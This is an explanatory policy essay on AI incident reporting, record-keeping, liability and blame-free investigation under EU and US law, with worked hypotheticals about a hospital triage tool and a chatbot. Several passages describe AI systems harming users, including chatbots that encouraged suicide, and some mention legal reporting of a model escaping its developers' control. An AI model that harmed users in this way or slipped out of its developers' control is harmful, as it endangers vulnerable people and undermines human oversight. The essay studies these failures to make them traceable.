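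Some skills are not worth keeping even at a low price. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI can change and even improve what doctors are good at, and mentions billing and scheduling among the tasks it could automate. A hospital has little reason to drill doctors in billing. To choose which skills to keep, an organisation could ask:

- Can somebody check the AI's answer without the skill? If a simple test would expose a wrong answer, as with the seed of P-256, people can safely forget how to find the answer themselves.
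- How bad would an uncaught error be, and could the organisation relearn the skill or hire someone before the damage was done?
- How quickly does the skill fade? Casner and colleagues' results suggest that pilots need to practise navigation and diagnosis more often than steering.
- Do trainees need it in order to learn something else that matters?
- How many people need it? One expert is too few, as the accounting firm discovered when its specialist left, but a hospital may need only enough skilled readers to audit a sample of scans.

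| Skill | Can people check the AI without it? | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments | Usually, because clashes are easy to see | Let it go, but keep written instructions |
| Steering an aircraft | No, and there may be only seconds to act | Train every pilot well, with some regular practice |
| Diagnosing an unusual illness | Seldom | Have doctors practise often, with cases they don't expect |
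| Investigating why an AI system failed | Seldom | Keep a small team and give it real failures to work on |

A rough calculation can help an organisation decide how much to spend on regular practice at finding faults. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a hidden fault that would cost £10 million, and practice raises the chance of catching it in time by 30 percentage points. Practice is worth up to £60,000 a year (0.02 × 0.3 × £10 million). The 2% will usually be a guess, and the result depends on whose losses the organisation counts. If patients, customers or job applicants would bear £9 million of the loss, a company that considered only its own share would spend no more than £6,000 a year.

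## Which laws and public bodies make AI failures traceable?

A company has little reason to look for hidden faults if it would bear only a tenth of the losses they cause. Laws can give it more reason by requiring it to report failures, keep records, open those records to outsiders or pay for the damage. The European Union has the most ambitious rules of this kind, but as of December 2026 several do not yet apply. The main American rules come from individual states and cover only a few companies.

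### Who has to report a failure

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and for ranking emergency patients by urgency. Under Article 73, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any malfunction or incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

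- death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The word "indirectly" matters because a person often acts on the software's output before the harm occurs, like the nurse who approved the triage tool's rating.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its AI system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This protects the evidence. But an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI led to the harm, so a company that never asks whether its software played a part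 can sincerely believe it has nothing to report.

Article 73 may not bind anyone yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

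Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind popular chatbots. These providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also accepted fixed reporting deadlines of two to 15 days.

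The July amendments also give the AI Office some Article 73 reports, mainly those about high-risk systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The AI Office must pass the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be the country where somebody was hurt.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 is mostly about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report losing control of a model or having its parameters stolen if someone is injured or dies as a result.

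| Law | Who reports | Deadline | What the public can see | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish reports | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports | In force |
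| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | In force |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports | Starts in January 2027 |

Mengesha and colleagues note that the two kinds of EU report go to different bodies, and that no body has a mandate to combine or publish them. National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents, so Commission officials could compare reports from different countries, but outside researchers could not. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

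The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, which could reveal patterns that no single report would. But Mengesha and colleagues found that the Act does not specify how to analyse the data. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible loss of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*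 (2026) reports that governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

None of this is binding. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau agrees with the declaration's contents but expects them to fail without regulators to follow up. The warnings also concern emergencies, so a company could keep every promise about them and never share evidence that its chatbot was slowly making some users more depressed.

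### Records, and who may see them

Investigators need records from before anybody knew there was a problem. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers, and the organisations that use the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for harms that appear as slowly as thalidomide's did. The July amendments postponed these duties too, to December 2027 or August 2028.

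The logging rules do not cover ordinary chatbot use, because a general-purpose chatbot is not a high-risk system unless its provider intends it for one of the listed purposes. No EU logging rule would therefore require a company to keep a conversation in which its chatbot discussed suicide with a user.

However, the AI Office can demand records that a company still has. Under the July amendments, it supervises systems made by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It can order a company to keep data and explain its system, and it can enter the company's offices and copy files. A company that refuses an inspection risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

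But the AI Office has these powers to enforce the Act, and few of the Act's rules concern what a chatbot tells a distressed user. The office might investigate if it suspected a company of breaking the ban on harmful manipulation. An order to keep data also cannot recover conversations the company has already deleted.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the national regulators, which could help expose a biased hiring program. But many of the duties to create those documents have been postponed.

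Independent researchers can also use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to request internal data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator first vets the researchers and their project, which must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025.

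Article 40 covers a chatbot if it is part of a designated service, as Grok is part of X, or if the Commission designates the chatbot itself. Designating ChatGPT as a search engine might not give researchers access to everything people do with it, because OpenAI could argue that a conversation about suicide is not a search. Because of privacy law, researchers would also be more likely to receive totals or anonymised samples than complete conversations.

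### Proving a claim in court

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes it easier for an injured person to get evidence and win compensation. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Products that reached the market earlier stay under rules from 1985. Each EU country must write the directive into its own law, so details will vary.

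Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an AI app to calculate her insulin doses. She takes the dose it recommends, her blood sugar drops sharply, and she falls and breaks her shoulder. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The company holds most of the evidence about the app.

She first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the dose and the hospital's record of her blood sugar. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, test results and other users' complaints. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who reads a document. It can also require the company to present complicated evidence in an understandable way.

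The court must presume that the app was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The app obviously malfunctioned during normal use.

Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the injury if injuries of that kind typically follow from such a defect. We would expect too much insulin to make blood sugar collapse, so this presumption would probably help her.

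She may still be unable to prove her case after disclosure, perhaps because even experts cannot explain why the model recommended that dose. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing that she entered 90 grams of carbohydrate when she had eaten 9.

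The directive's preamble lists missing logs as an example of a broken safety rule. A court could therefore presume that a product is defective if its provider ignored a legal duty to build logging into it. But claimants cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's logging duties while those duties are on hold.

These rules reverse the presumption that worked against the British sub-postmasters. But a presumption only determines who pays, so the woman could win without anyone finding out what was wrong with the app. The company might also settle privately. EU countries have to publish final judgments from their higher courts in these cases, but many disputes never reach those courts.

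The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover discrimination or lost income without such damage, so a good applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejected could not use it. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with a wider range of claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

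### Investigators who do not assign blame

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and some serious accidents on roads, railways and water. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to act. Federal law bars people from using the board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, although they can still use the facts its investigators collect. Manufacturers, airlines and unions lend technical experts to an investigation, but they may not send lawyers or insurers.

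In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

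The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone, and the board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The board also found that contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent about automation, and weak state oversight. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Judging her conduct did not require knowing why the software kept losing track of Herzberg's path, but engineers needed to know this to prevent another death.

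The AI Office, by contrast, investigates when it suspects that a company has broken the AI Act, and it has to tell the company about possible fines when it inspects. Employees then have good reason to consult a lawyer before they explain a mistake.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, but neither the United States nor the EU has set up such a board for AI. In 2022 the US government created a similar board for major hacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. In one case, it investigated hackers who had used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' emails, and it reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained the key. The State Department had discovered the intrusion partly because it paid extra for detailed logs.

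The cyber board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members during another investigation. A board for AI would need the power to demand records and members whom a government could not easily remove. It would also have to choose its cases carefully, since AI failures are far more common than plane crashes.

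Existing bodies could do some of the work in fields they already know. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, for example, examines failures in health care without assigning blame, and the law restricts disclosure of what staff tell it. Such a body would understand a hospital's staffing and routines better than a general AI board, but it would need to hire people who can read a model's logs.

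### A patient in the wrong queue

Suppose the earlier triage failure, in which either of two flawed tools would have kept a man with blood poisoning waiting, happened in an EU hospital in January 2027. The man might not know that software had rated him, and his family would see only an overworked nurse and a long wait. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but not until December 2027 at the earliest.

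If someone at the hospital suspected the tool, its maker might already have to report the incident. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients usually counts as a medical device, and EU medical device law separately requires makers to report incidents, normally within 15 days. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers of such devices to report under the Act only when an incident breaches fundamental rights. The medical device authorities would therefore receive the most useful report, and they would need staff who understand AI.

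The AI Act would not yet require anyone to keep logs, so the investigation would depend on whatever logs the hospital's contract required or the maker happened to store. If the tool reached the market after 9 December 2026, the man could ask a court for the logs under the new directive. The maker might argue that the second tool would have made him wait anyway. The directive does not define causation, so national courts would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

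That defence would at least expose the second tool's flaw. The second tool had harmed nobody, so nobody had a duty to report it as a serious incident. If the case settled early, the hospital could replace the first tool and leave the second in service. An independent safety investigation would be more likely to find both flaws, because it would aim to prevent the next delay.

Most of the gaps in this case should close by the end of 2028 if the EU keeps to its new timetable. The man would learn about the software, the hospital would have to warn the provider, and the logs would exist for at least six months. The main remaining gap would be that no body has the job of explaining the whole failure, including the nurse's workload and the flaw that had not yet hurt anyone.

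### A small rise in suicides

As an example of a diffuse harm, suppose a popular chatbot raised the suicide rate among its users from 10 to 12 per 100,000 a year. With 100 million users, that would mean 2,000 extra deaths a year. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that any chatbot has such an effect.

Companies would report little of this under the reporting laws. Article 55 covers a death to which a model contributed, but a company seldom learns that a user has died. Under SB 53, 2,000 separate deaths would not qualify as a catastrophe, because the threshold of 50 applies to a single incident. Article 73 would not normally apply, since a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk.

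Lawsuits would expose some cases. Mengesha and colleagues mention wrongful-death suits over people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, sometimes over thousands of messages. A conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a suicide could be strong evidence about that death. But these cases come to court because a family found shocking conversations, so they would reveal little about subtler effects on other users.

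In most of the deaths, a family with no such conversation would face a simple arithmetical problem. Of every 12 suicides among users, 10 would have happened without the chatbot. The chance that it caused any particular one is therefore

(12 − 10) / 12 = 1/6, or about 17%.

A court that asks whether the chatbot was more likely than not the cause would reject all 12,000 claims, even though the chatbot caused 2,000 of the deaths. The directive's presumptions might not help, because each family would still have to show that a causal link was likely. Based on the figures alone, the chance that the chatbot caused any given death would exceed 50% only if the chatbot more than doubled the suicide rate.

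A board modelled on the transport investigators also would not find the pattern by examining one death at a time. Somebody would have to compare suicide rates among people with different exposure to the chatbot. Health agencies have the death records, and the company has the usage records and the dates of its updates. None of the laws described above requires anyone to link these data.

A California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, would provide part of the missing information. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. Researchers now have only the figures that companies choose to release. But a referral shows that a chatbot detected a user's distress, not that it harmed them, and an operator whose chatbot missed every warning sign would report no referrals. The law also covers only chatbots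 that can meet people's social needs, so companies may dispute whether it includes general assistants.

### Cost, secrecy and candour

The EU has already accepted part of the argument about cost. In the July regulation, it explains the delays by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also simplifies some duties for smaller firms, a category that now includes companies with up to about 750 employees, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

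Storage cost is a weak objection to keeping logs for software that handles text. If a triage tool records 50 kilobytes for each of 100,000 patients a year, the total is 5 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Companies spend far more on securing the records, answering requests and checking whether each complaint might be a serious incident than on storing the data. A small firm with one product might reasonably need a simpler form, but it would still need to keep the log.

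Companies also worry that investigators or rivals will learn their trade secrets. The laws deal with this mostly by limiting who sees the evidence. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, a platform can ask a regulator to change a researcher's request if answering it would expose confidential information. Confidentiality is reasonable for source code, but harder to justify for the number of complaints about a product or the date a company changed it, since these could help investigators a lot without revealing much to competitors.

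Privacy is a stronger objection, especially for chatbots. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including many that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order, which lasted several months, broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the dispute. Requiring companies to keep every conversation for years would create the same problem on a larger scale, and a thief or a hostile government could misuse the records. People might also stop telling a chatbot that they were suicidal, which could itself cause harm. A law could instead require companies to keep a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and to preserve a full conversation only after a complaint or an apparent emergency.

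Too many reports can also bury the important ones. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports a year, 100 of which each point to a different new fault, and its staff can examine 500. If they choose at random, they will find about five of the faults. If a narrower law produced 1,000 reports that included 60 of the faults, the same staff would find about 30. But the other 40 faults would go unreported, and they would probably include many that nobody yet recognises as serious.

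A regulator could avoid some of this loss by collecting brief reports widely and investigating only a few in depth. Software could group these reports by product and version, so that 20 mild complaints about the same update would stand out. The law could also make companies publish how much people use each product, as California does with self-driving cars.

The most difficult objection is that liability discourages honesty. According to act legal, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a report can still help a claimant who obtains it through a court, particularly if the company wrote that its AI probably contributed to a death. The new liability rules may therefore make companies more careful about both safety and what they write down.

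In American aviation, pilots and other staff can describe their mistakes to a confidential reporting system run by NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes their names, and the regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

AI companies could have a similar arrangement for near misses, such as the second triage tool's blind spot. It should not cover injuries, because a patient who cannot use the company's records in court may have no other way to prove what happened. It would also have to protect individual employees, since an engineer who notices a fault may fear their employer more than a regulator.
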